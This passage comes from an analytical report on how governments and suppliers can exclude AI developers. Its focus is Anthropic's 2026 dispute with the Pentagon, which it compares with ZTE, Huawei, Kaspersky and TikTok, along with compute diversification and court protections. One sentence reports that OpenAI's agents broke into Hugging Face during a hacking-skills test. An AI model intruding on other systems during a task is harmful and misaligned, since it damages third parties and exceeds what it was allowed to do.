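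| OpenAI | Italian privacy order, 2023 | None | One day | Four weeks of Italian business | Readmitted after changing its practices |

The speed of the damage depended mainly on whether the company had substitutes for what it lost. ZTE had no replacement for Qualcomm's chips and stopped operating within weeks, while Huawei had stockpiled chips, its own chip designers and, for a time, a foreign factory to make its designs. The damage also depended on whether the company lost an input or a market. Without chips, ZTE and Huawei had less to sell anywhere in the world. Kaspersky wrote its software in Moscow, so losing the US market did not affect what it could sell in other countries, such as Turkey.

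A company's home government could help when it had something to bargain with. The United States and China bargained over both ZTE and TikTok, and Huawei could fall back on a huge domestic market whose government wanted it to succeed. Russia could do little for Kaspersky in the United States, because the company's Russian ties were the whole objection. Kaspersky stayed in business by selling in other markets, but that did not get it readmitted to the United States.

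A company needed something to concede to get back in. ZTE paid a fine and replaced managers, ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business, and OpenAI changed its privacy practices. Kaspersky and Huawei had nothing to offer that would have satisfied the US government, and they are still shut out. The government also has to want a deal. Trump, for example, wanted progress on trade with China and had promised to save TikTok, which well over a hundred million Americans used.

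Anthropic's two exclusions in 2026 fit this pattern. It got its models readmitted in June by offering better safeguards and closer cooperation, but it would not give up its usage limits and remains excluded from military systems.

### How far does this apply to an American developer?

An American developer can make constitutional claims that most foreign companies can't, but those claims don't guarantee a win. Kaspersky and TikTok, which both operated in the United States, made constitutional claims and lost. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it by name without a trial, and lost in 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, the court that later upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. TikTok made a free-speech argument and lost in the Supreme Court. In both cases Congress had passed a law, and the government could point to an owner or a headquarters in a rival country. Anthropic did better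 in California, where it challenged officials' orders rather than an act of Congress, and the government could not claim that a foreign power controlled it.

Domestic allies help a company more. Anthropic has American shareholders, suppliers and customers who lose money when it is shut out, and members of both parties questioned the June order. ZTE's American suppliers also lost sales, but ZTE had so little support in Congress that the Senate voted in June 2018 to reverse its rescue. House and Senate negotiators later dropped the provision.

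An American developer excluded by the US government is at a great disadvantage because it has no other home state. No foreign leader will call the president on its behalf or offer a trade concession, and it has no protected domestic market to fall back on. Foreign customers can't make up for this, because an export order can cut them off too, and a developer that has lost its American cloud suppliers has little to sell them.

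In November 2020, Chinese authorities halted a share offering that would have valued Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, at more than $300 billion. Ten days earlier, its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators. Ant had no realistic way to challenge the decision in court. It restructured its business, paid a fine of about $1 billion, and in 2023 bought back shares at a valuation of around $79 billion. By contrast, Anthropic won a quick injunction and completed its share offering in the same year that its government blacklisted it. Independent courts can therefore partly make up for the lack of a supportive home government, provided that they act quickly and the government obeys them.

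A frontier developer would also have less time to recover. Huawei took five years to nearly regain its earlier revenue, and it could wait that long because telecoms carriers keep equipment for many years. An AI developer that lost its compute for even one year would fall about one or two model generations behind. It might survive as a company, as all five did, but still lose its place among the leaders.

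### The problem with famous cases

Severe exclusions are more likely to become famous. The Entity List names many organisations, most of them little known, and some lost only a minor supplier. Officials also settle disputes privately, or get what they want by threat without issuing a formal order. A list of well-known cases leaves these out, so it makes a typical exclusion look faster and more damaging than it probably is.

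The same list overstates how often companies survive, because companies usually have to be large before their troubles make international news. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese start-up that planned to make memory chips, went on the Entity List in October 2018. Its American equipment suppliers withdrew within days, and it had to halt its plans for mass production. An American judge acquitted it of stealing trade secrets in 2024, but it had no other products to sell and too little money to wait that long.

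Even if the five companies were a random sample, their survival would prove little about the risk of failure. Suppose each had the same probability p of failing after an exclusion, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 45 percent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so their survival is compatible with a failure risk anywhere from almost zero to nearly one half. The sample also can't show how often governments exclude companies, because all five were chosen for having been excluded.

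## Do safety commitments themselves make exclusion more likely?

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Ten months later it had blacklisted Anthropic and arranged for the other three to work on its classified networks. Anthropic was the only one of the four that refused the Pentagon's terms, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that its safety commitments led to its exclusion.

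Safety commitments have probably contributed to exclusion. Limits on what a government may do with a model made exclusion more likely in Anthropic's case, but safeguards against misuse by the public seem to make it less likely.

### Four explanations for the blacklisting

If Anthropic's usage limits caused its exclusion, a company's treatment should depend on the terms it accepts, and the timing fits this fairly well. According to the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in autumn 2025, before Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses in democracies. When Hegseth threatened the company on 24 February, his only condition was that it accept "all lawful uses". Michael later told CNBC that Anthropic "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted",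 as quoted by DefenseScoop. But the Pentagon had worked under the same two limits since 2024, and officials objected to them only when they decided that no supplier should set any.

By then the limits may also have begun to look less theoretical. On 3 January US forces used Claude, through Palantir's software, in an operation against Venezuela. According to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*, Anthropic executives reportedly raised concerns about this with Palantir, which told the government. Anthropic denied objecting. In his memo, Michael complains that the company's leaders questioned a military use of their technology, apparently referring to the same episode.

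The second explanation is that officials were punishing public criticism. In that case, a company that refused the terms quietly should lose only the contract, and the punishment should grow with the publicity. Michael's memo supports this, describing a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" that became an unacceptable threat in several steps, including Anthropic's hostility in the press. Judge Lin also found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. However, Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused his terms. The quarrel was already in the newspapers by then, partly because officials had been talking to reporters.

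Amodei's harshest criticism can't have influenced the designation. In a memo to staff on 27 February, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". The memo became public on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination.

The third explanation is partisan conflict, and Amodei partly believed it. In the memo, he blamed Anthropic's treatment on its failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation, as well as on the limits it set. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke", while Hegseth mocked its "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement with long ties to AI safety. The tension also predated the contract dispute. In autumn 2025, Amodei published a statement answering what he called "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances".

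But partisan dislike should produce fairly steady hostility, and the administration's behaviour was erratic. It gave Anthropic the Pentagon agreement in July 2025 and a government-wide agreement the next month. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that Amodei had a private dinner with Trump in September 2026 and attended his summit for AI executives. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump called him a "perfect little angel" in a hostile post the same month.

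The fourth explanation is that the government wants control over the most capable models, whoever makes them. Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official conceded in February that the military could not easily replace Claude because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications. This would explain why Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and why he gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it. The fourth explanation also accounts for the June export order better than the other three do, since OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later. But it can't explain the boycott, because a government that valued Claude so highly had no reason to stop its contractors from using it.

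### What the Pentagon's other suppliers accepted

xAI gave the Pentagon what it wanted first. On 23 February an official confirmed that the company had agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI signed four days later and Google in late April.

| Company | Uses the Pentagon may make | Limits the company states | Control over safeguards |
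| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | Not public |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, no high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
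| Anthropic (terms it offered) | Lawful uses outside its two limits | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic can't alter a model after delivering it |

OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it claims to have kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against automated decisions such as social credit scores. The weapons clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's models direct autonomous weapons on their own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. Anthropic's limit would have applied whether or not the law required it.

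OpenAI's surveillance clause is stronger, at least since the amendment of 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement. The military may lawfully analyse commercial data on Americans, and its wish to do so had been one of the obstacles in the talks with Anthropic. OpenAI thus won a limit on something the law arguably allows, although the words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" give the Pentagon some leeway.

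OpenAI argues that its limits are also easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards and can update the classifiers meant to detect forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI also says that models that run only in the cloud can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need software on the weapon itself. That claim is too strong, because a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that has a working connection.

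These arrangements fit poorly with the Pentagon's stated case against Anthropic. Michael feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, but it had no technical means of doing so, whereas OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards around the models it supplies. If officials mainly feared that a supplier would interfere in an operation, they should have found OpenAI's terms harder to accept than Anthropic's.

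It is still uncertain exactly what OpenAI accepted. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document by suing the government. A separate paper signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to that version of the contract. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. In the released copy of the 27 February agreement, the corresponding passage is blacked out.

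Google's limits look weaker. Under its contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). The contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful operations. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

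### Why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits

One reading is that OpenAI's limits have little force, so the Pentagon conceded nothing by accepting them. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Altman's announcement also gives this reading some support. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles and "reflects them in law and policy", as quoted by The Intercept (2026), which suggests that the contract mostly restates rules the Pentagon already followed. On this reading, Anthropic's limits did cause its exclusion, because only they would have prevented anything.

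Alternatively, the two companies' limits may have been close in substance, and officials may have objected to Anthropic itself. The 2 March amendment supports this explanation. Michael's email to Amodei two days later does too, because it said they were "very close" to a deal, which suggests that officials did not find Anthropic's terms intolerable.

These facts fit together best if the dispute was over who had the final say. The Pentagon would accept contractual limits as long as they followed the government's own reading of the law. In his meeting with Amodei, Hegseth objected to any supplier holding "veto power" over the military, and Google's contract rules out a veto in almost the same words. OpenAI kept control of its software but accepted that the law would decide which uses were allowed. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even if the government considered them lawful.

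If this is right, a developer can state nearly the same values as Anthropic and avoid exclusion by letting the government interpret them. But the developer would give up much of the protection that usage limits provide, since they matter most when the government interprets its own powers broadly. OpenAI could still terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but doing so might put it in the same position as Anthropic.

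OpenAI's experience also isn't a clean test, because its negotiations were affected by Anthropic's. The Pentagon was about to lose the only model in its classified systems, which gave OpenAI a strong bargaining position. But officials could point to what was happening to Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports an acknowledgement that the fight was useful for setting the tone of talks with the other three labs. The Pentagon might have treated OpenAI's limits less favorably if OpenAI had been the first to insist on them.

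### Weak safeguards can lead to exclusion too

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms without any reported limits, but other governments still shut out its model. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people had used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both restored access within weeks, after Musk's companies promised stronger safeguards. The US military was not put off. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

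On 16 November California sued OpenAI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The suit has not excluded OpenAI from anything so far, but a court could impose conditions on how it operates in California, where it has its headquarters.

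The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Anthropic lists the inquiry among its political risks, but the subpoena to OpenAI makes it unlikely that the agency was simply punishing a company for its safety commitments. Both companies sell powerful models to the public, which is reason enough for a consumer regulator to take an interest.

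Even the June export order began with a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, and the company got its models back on sale partly by strengthening those safeguards. A developer that neglected safeguards to avoid looking "woke" would not improve its standing with Indonesia or California, and it might give the Commerce Department a stronger reason to issue another order.

### What Anthropic told investors

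Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also says that agencies might target it selectively, including through "immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Rahman counts 219 people approved for H-1B skilled-worker visas through Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years.

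Companies include such warnings to protect themselves, because shareholders may sue if a risk they left out later materialises. Adding one more warning has almost no downside, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that companies often include warnings about government action, particularly if they sell to the government. The passage therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought political retaliation was possible, but not how likely they thought it was.

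Statements about the past are more informative because a company can get into trouble if they are false. In a passage quoted by Lansing, Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face, and could do so again. Officials can use a developer's published reports of its models' failures against it, while a secretive rival with the same failures may escape notice. Honest testing could therefore put a company at a disadvantage even if it had no quarrel with the Pentagon.

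Stanciuc reports that Anthropic expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy. Presumably its managers think this is worth the risk, though they may also expect to benefit from the rules they support. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, and endorsed a far weaker one, SB 53. So officials who see its safety advocacy as commercial self-interest are not always being partisan.

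### What the commitments earn

Anthropic's business grew quickly during the dispute, and its limits may have helped. In the first weeks, more than 500 businesses passed $1 million a year in spending with Anthropic, for a combined total of at least $500 million a year. If the dispute won over one in five of them, their spending would at least match the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year.

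The true proportion is probably much lower. Companies mostly buy Claude because it writes good code, and many of the 500 were presumably existing customers whose use was growing. Amodei said in his autumn 2025 statement that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months while the company deployed AI responsibly. This shows that a company can act responsibly and still grow quickly, but OpenAI also grew fast in the same period without Anthropic's limits.

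The commercial case for safety commitments depends heavily on whether courts and suppliers can keep exclusions mild. Suppose that the commitments raise a developer's revenue by 1 percent but create a one-in-ten chance each year of an exclusion. If the exclusion would cost a tenth of the year's revenue, the expected loss is also 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), and the developer breaks even. If it would cost four-fifths, as a fully enforced boycott might, the expected loss is 8 percent, eight times the gain.

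Strict limits may also help a developer keep its staff, since some people have left companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the company's military contracts. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two researchers left Google DeepMind in October, and cites a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to. These are few departures for a company of Google's size, though they matter more if the people leaving are hard to replace. They don't show that Anthropic gained anyone.

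Foreign governments have less reason to value the limits than one might expect. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, and by January 2026 Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A European ministry might still trust a supplier that had resisted the US government, or admire its safety testing. But it would have to consider that the US government had recently ordered that supplier to cut off every foreigner, and might do so again.

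### What so few cases can establish about cause

Comparing the Pentagon's four suppliers can't show why it excluded Anthropic. Anthropic was the only one to refuse the terms, the most openly critical of the Pentagon, the one with the worst White House relations, and the only one with a model in the classified systems. Any of these four differences could explain why it was the company excluded. Even a random choice would have picked Anthropic one time in four.

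The order of events and the officials' words are better evidence than the comparison. They suggest that the limits were necessary for the February exclusion, because Hegseth offered to drop his threat if Anthropic gave them up and no other event explains his deadline. The limits were probably not sufficient, because the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and neither limit required a government-wide ban or a boycott. Public criticism and partisan hostility are the most likely reasons for the ban and the boycott, but they are almost impossible to separate because the same officials expressed both in the same posts.

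Officials' statements are also imperfect evidence, since people don't always know or state their real motives. Hegseth may have wanted to make an example of somebody, and a company already unpopular with his supporters was a convenient choice. Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth announced the decision, so he may have given the reasons he thought would survive in court.

The evidence also comes from one administration in one year. A different government might not care about a company's politics but might object just as strongly to a veto over military operations, so the company's limits on use could still lead to exclusion even if its advocacy did not. It would help to know how the Pentagon would treat a developer that refused the same terms without publicity, or while on good terms with the president, but no other frontier developer is known to have refused them.

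## What can a developer do to become harder to exclude?

A developer can protect itself fairly well against one supplier that wants to leave, and somewhat against a government that pressures suppliers. It has very little protection against a direct order from its own government. Some steps that make Anthropic safer from its suppliers also tie it more closely to the United States.

### Spreading compute across suppliers

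Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software, which it calls an orchestration layer, assigns each piece of work to a chip and a cloud provider. Forlini quotes Anthropic as saying this software took "years of significant investment to build".

A developer that uses several suppliers is much less likely to lose all of them but more likely to lose at least one. Suppose that each of four suppliers has a 5 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent, while the chance that all four leave is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. With a single supplier, both chances would be 5 percent.

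This calculation fails when a government causes the departures, because they are then no longer independent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell to the US military, so an order to military contractors would reach all four on the same day.

Even if only one supplier leaves, a developer needs spare capacity to move the work elsewhere. If it has four equal suppliers, all fully used, and one leaves, it loses a quarter of its compute however good its software is. To avoid any loss, it would have to buy a third more compute than it needs, so that any three suppliers could do all the work. Anthropic, which expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026, would have to pay roughly another $23 billion a year for chips that mostly sat idle.

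Anthropic has no such reserve. The analyst Patience cites a November survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage caps or similar limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. In an emergency Anthropic could use its research chips to serve customers, but would then fall behind on its next model.

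Longer notice periods would help a developer more than adding a fifth supplier. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A supplier that leaves on 90 days' notice could therefore create a gap of 9 to 15 months. A developer could ask for a year's notice in each contract, though suppliers would probably charge for it.

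### Why work doesn't move freely between chips

Anthropic can copy a finished model to another data centre fairly easily, but making it run fast on a different chip is harder. Engineers tune the kernels, the small programs that carry out each mathematical operation, to a particular chip's memory and layout, so a kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another.

Meta uses Nvidia and AMD processors alongside its own MTIA chips, partly to avoid depending on one seller. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers moved 16 kernels from GPUs to an MTIA chip. Eleven ran well enough to use unchanged, and five needed rewriting. Some of the code had relied on certain GPUs filling unspecified values with zeros. The most complex kernels needed a different design for the new chip.

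Sometimes engineers must change the model too. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta and AMD engineers report that years of Nvidia-specific tuning hindered their training of recommendation models on AMD chips. They got good results by revising the models to suit the AMD chip, which has 1.6 times the memory of the Nvidia chip they compared it with. Language models have a different structure, but Apple had a similar problem with its training system. *AXLearn* (2025) reports that a compiler for many chips gave reasonable speed, but that the best performance on GPUs and Trainium still required hand-tuned code.

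AI agents are reducing the labor this work requires. *KernelGenBench* (2026) had Claude Code, using the Opus 4.6 model, write kernels for 110 operations on six hardware platforms. Between 83 and 96 percent of the kernels were correct. The five non-Nvidia platforms took 1.67 to 2 times as long as Nvidia's, or at most 18 hours instead of 9. That delay is trivial, but on one platform the code ran at only 0.18 times the speed of the reference version, compared with 0.86 on Nvidia. At that speed, a developer would need nearly five times as many chips to do the same work. Newer models would probably do better.

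Anthropic has already done this work for its four chip families, so it can move some tasks between them quickly. But its mix of chips may become less varied. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that chips from Broadcom, Google's TPU partner, will make up over 70 percent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. Anthropic would then depend more on one chip supplier, even though it would depend less on any one cloud provider.

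Anthropic is also planning its own chip, as SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported in August. 鲍, in *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, reports that the company has hired Amir Salek, who founded Google's custom-chip business and led its first seven generations of TPU. Anthropic also plans to design hardware with Samsung and has placed a first order of about $250 million with Fractile, a British start-up. Its own chip would free Anthropic from a rival's product plans, but the company would still need another company's factory and the few suppliers of advanced memory and packaging.

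### Leasing data centres instead of renting cloud service

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and houses them in data centres that only it uses. It commits to each building before choosing the chips. Other companies own and run the sites, the first of which opened in 2026.

Anthropic owns little of this infrastructure. According to Global Data Center Hub, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Macquarie (2026) announced a data-centre company, Theseus, that will build sites for Anthropic as the main tenant. Macquarie's funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the company. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at TeraWulf's Kentucky site, and TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in 2027 and 2028,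 according to capefearadvisors.

The plan protects Anthropic mainly against suppliers that are also its rivals. A landlord with no AI model of its own gains nothing if Claude gets worse, and it would struggle to find another tenant of that size. Landlords may also resist government pressure on intermediaries better than cloud providers do, because many have no military contracts to lose. But their lenders may be more exposed, because large banks depend heavily on the goodwill of federal regulators. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) reports that four financial firms, including Bank of America and Citi, are working with Broadcom on a $63 billion deal to pay for Anthropic's compute, with deliveries due to start in 2027.

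Anthropic's biggest new dependence is on Broadcom, which supplies the chips, leases them and lends Anthropic money for the rent. The loans could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Rijo explains that the interest is added to the debt every quarter, so at the normal 9 percent rate a note left unpaid for five years would grow by 56 percent (1.0225²⁰ = 1.56). Broadcom also depends on Anthropic, which it expects to be its largest compute customer in 2027.

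The most dangerous terms are those on default. According to KSL, Anthropic has warned that certain missed payments or other breaches could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once and limit its use of Broadcom's loans to pay them. If an exclusion cut Anthropic's income for long enough, it could therefore lose its chips as well, though its cash makes this unlikely soon.

Some of the power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Anthropic must pay for the compute even if it goes unused, and cover uncapped fuel costs. If a government closed Anthropic's main markets in the third year of such a contract, the company would owe payments for another 17 years.

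New leases also take time to help. Much of the new capacity arrives in 2027 and 2028, while Anthropic could lose SpaceX's capacity by the middle of 2027. Some of the smaller suppliers may never deliver. Patience reports that Lambda missed a lease deadline, which lets Anthropic end their $34.9 billion contract, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing Nscale has not yet found.

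### What cash and a stock listing can buy

Cash gives a developer longer to recover from an exclusion, though it can't prevent one. The $146.7 billion of cash and credit that Anthropic had before its listing would cover its expected compute payments for about two years (146.7 / 69.8 = 2.1) with no revenue. The money would run out sooner than that, because the payments are rising, the company must also pay its staff, and banks may refuse to lend to a company in serious trouble with its government. The share offering has since added to these funds, although Anthropic's prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell alongside the company.

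That is more than enough to survive a ban like the one in June. It would help much less if suppliers refused to sell, as ZTE found in 2018, when it had money but nobody could legally supply its parts.

The listing also gives Anthropic funding that doesn't depend on its suppliers. Google and Amazon tie the funding they have promised to revenue targets or compute milestones, while stock market investors set no such conditions. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so it is hard for worried investors to force a change of policy.

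In return, Anthropic must publish far more about itself. Anyone who wants to pressure the company, including officials and competitors, can now read when SpaceX may give notice and which contracts depend on outside financing. A public threat can also lower the share price immediately. At the offer price, which valued Anthropic at nearly $1.5 trillion, a 5 percent fall would cost shareholders about $75 billion, and some of them might blame management for the quarrel rather than the official who made the threat.

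### The law against coercing intermediaries

The First Amendment gives American developers some protection when officials threaten their suppliers. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book wholesaler lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with a reminder that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to check what the wholesaler had done. The commission had no power to ban books, but the wholesaler stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, and that the publishers could sue even though the commission had threatened only the wholesaler.

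The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by insurers if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices let the case go ahead. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade third parties to avoid it, but they may not threaten those parties with government power in order to punish or suppress the group's speech.

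Hegseth's boycott looks like a clear example of such a threat, since he announced it publicly and criticised Anthropic's opinions in the same post. An official who made the threat privately would be harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused their posts to be removed. A developer could face the same problem if a cloud provider dropped it after a private phone call, because the provider could easily say that it had needed the chips.

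National security claims weaken this protection further. The rule covers threats meant to suppress speech, so a government that gives a plausible security reason can argue that speech had nothing to do with its decision. Judges are reluctant to second-guess such reasons, as the D.C. Circuit was in September. The rule also doesn't cover a supplier that drops a developer for its own reasons, and it offers little help against an act of Congress like the one that took TikTok offline.

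Courts also act more slowly than suppliers. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff wrote to urge Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site, and both did so within days. About five months later, an appeals court ordered him to stop pressuring the companies. The NRA waited six years for its Supreme Court ruling, and in 2025 a lower court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time. Anthropic got its injunction in 17 days, but its final ruling in California took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's decision took 200.

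### Allies, and being hard to replace

Anthropic had substantial support from its industry in court. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four associations, argued that if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security finding, the procurement rules would protect no one, and companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Many of the associations' members sell technology to the government and use Claude in doing so. Employees of rival developers also filed in Anthropic's support.

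A company can oppose the Pentagon through an association without drawing attention to itself. This makes allies easier to gather, but they risk little, so their support is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure. Google belongs to one of the associations that filed the brief, yet it signed a classified contract with the Pentagon six days later. The D.C. Circuit later ruled against Anthropic despite the brief.

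Political spending carries a risk for a developer that wants stricter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Such spending may win the company allies in Congress, who could narrow the supply-chain laws or demand reasons for an export order. It also gives an administration that opposes regulation another reason to treat Anthropic as a political opponent.

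Being hard to replace protects a developer against every route to exclusion, because a government or supplier that excluded it would hurt itself. But an unusually capable model can attract restrictions, as Mythos did in June.

A wide customer base also helps, because no single buyer can then do much harm by leaving. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but none supplied more than 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Cloud marketplaces still handled almost half of its sales, so losing one would do much more damage than losing any single buyer.

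### Could Anthropic move abroad?

Other governments have shown some interest in hosting Anthropic. In April 2026, British officials reportedly drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second share listing there. Neither step would have taken the company out of American jurisdiction.

Moving Anthropic's headquarters would not achieve this either, because US export law applies to technology and people as well as to companies. Sending a model trained in the United States to London would be an export, which the Commerce Department could block with another is-informed letter. Anthropic would also need chips, and the department controls many foreign-made ones because their makers use American technology, as Huawei found in 2020.

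American staff would remain subject to US rules wherever they lived. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred US citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and many American engineers had to stop work within days.

Anthropic's long leases also make it harder to leave the United States. It can't transfer a 20-year lease in Kentucky to London, and Theseus will look for its first sites mainly in the United States, even though much of its money comes from Singapore. If it relocated, Anthropic would also lose some of its standing as an American company, which helped it in court and in Congress. Opening data centres abroad might still protect it against local power shortages or a dispute with one landlord, but it would not have exempted foreign users from the June order, which covered them wherever the servers were.

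### Which defences work against which route?

| Defence | A supplier leaves by choice | Government pressure on suppliers | Government order to the developer | Main cost or new dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several clouds and chip types | Good, given spare capacity | Weak, because most big suppliers sell to the same government | None | Extra chips and constant retuning |
| Anthropic Direct | Good, but mostly from 2027 | Some | None | Broadcom, lenders and 20-year power contracts |
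| Cash and a listing | Buy time | Buy time, if somebody will sell | Buy time | Disclosure and nervous shareholders |
| Courts | Contract and antitrust claims only | Good, but slow | Weak | Judges' willingness to question security claims |
| Allies and scarce abilities | Some | Some | Some | Staying ahead, and political opponents |
| Moving abroad | Little | Little | Almost none | A second government |

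The measures in the table offer the least protection against direct orders. In June, it would have made no difference whether Anthropic had used three cloud providers or ten, or owned all its data centres.

Anthropic could have reduced the damage fairly cheaply by verifying its customers' nationality in advance, which would have let it keep serving Americans, whom the order did not cover. Such checks would reduce users' privacy and deter some of them, and foreign customers would know that Anthropic had prepared to cut them off. The checks would also make a ban on foreigners less disruptive for Americans, so officials might impose one more readily.

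A government that followed its own procedures would be harder still to resist. Anthropic's best arguments in the Pentagon case concern officials' angry posts, missing notice and skipped steps. As TechNet points out, the 2018 law also lets the defence secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence issue much broader orders, which can require agencies to remove a product they already use. These officials must first consult a federal council and give the company 30 days to respond. If they followed these steps and didn't mention Anthropic's opinions, the company would have far less to show a judge.

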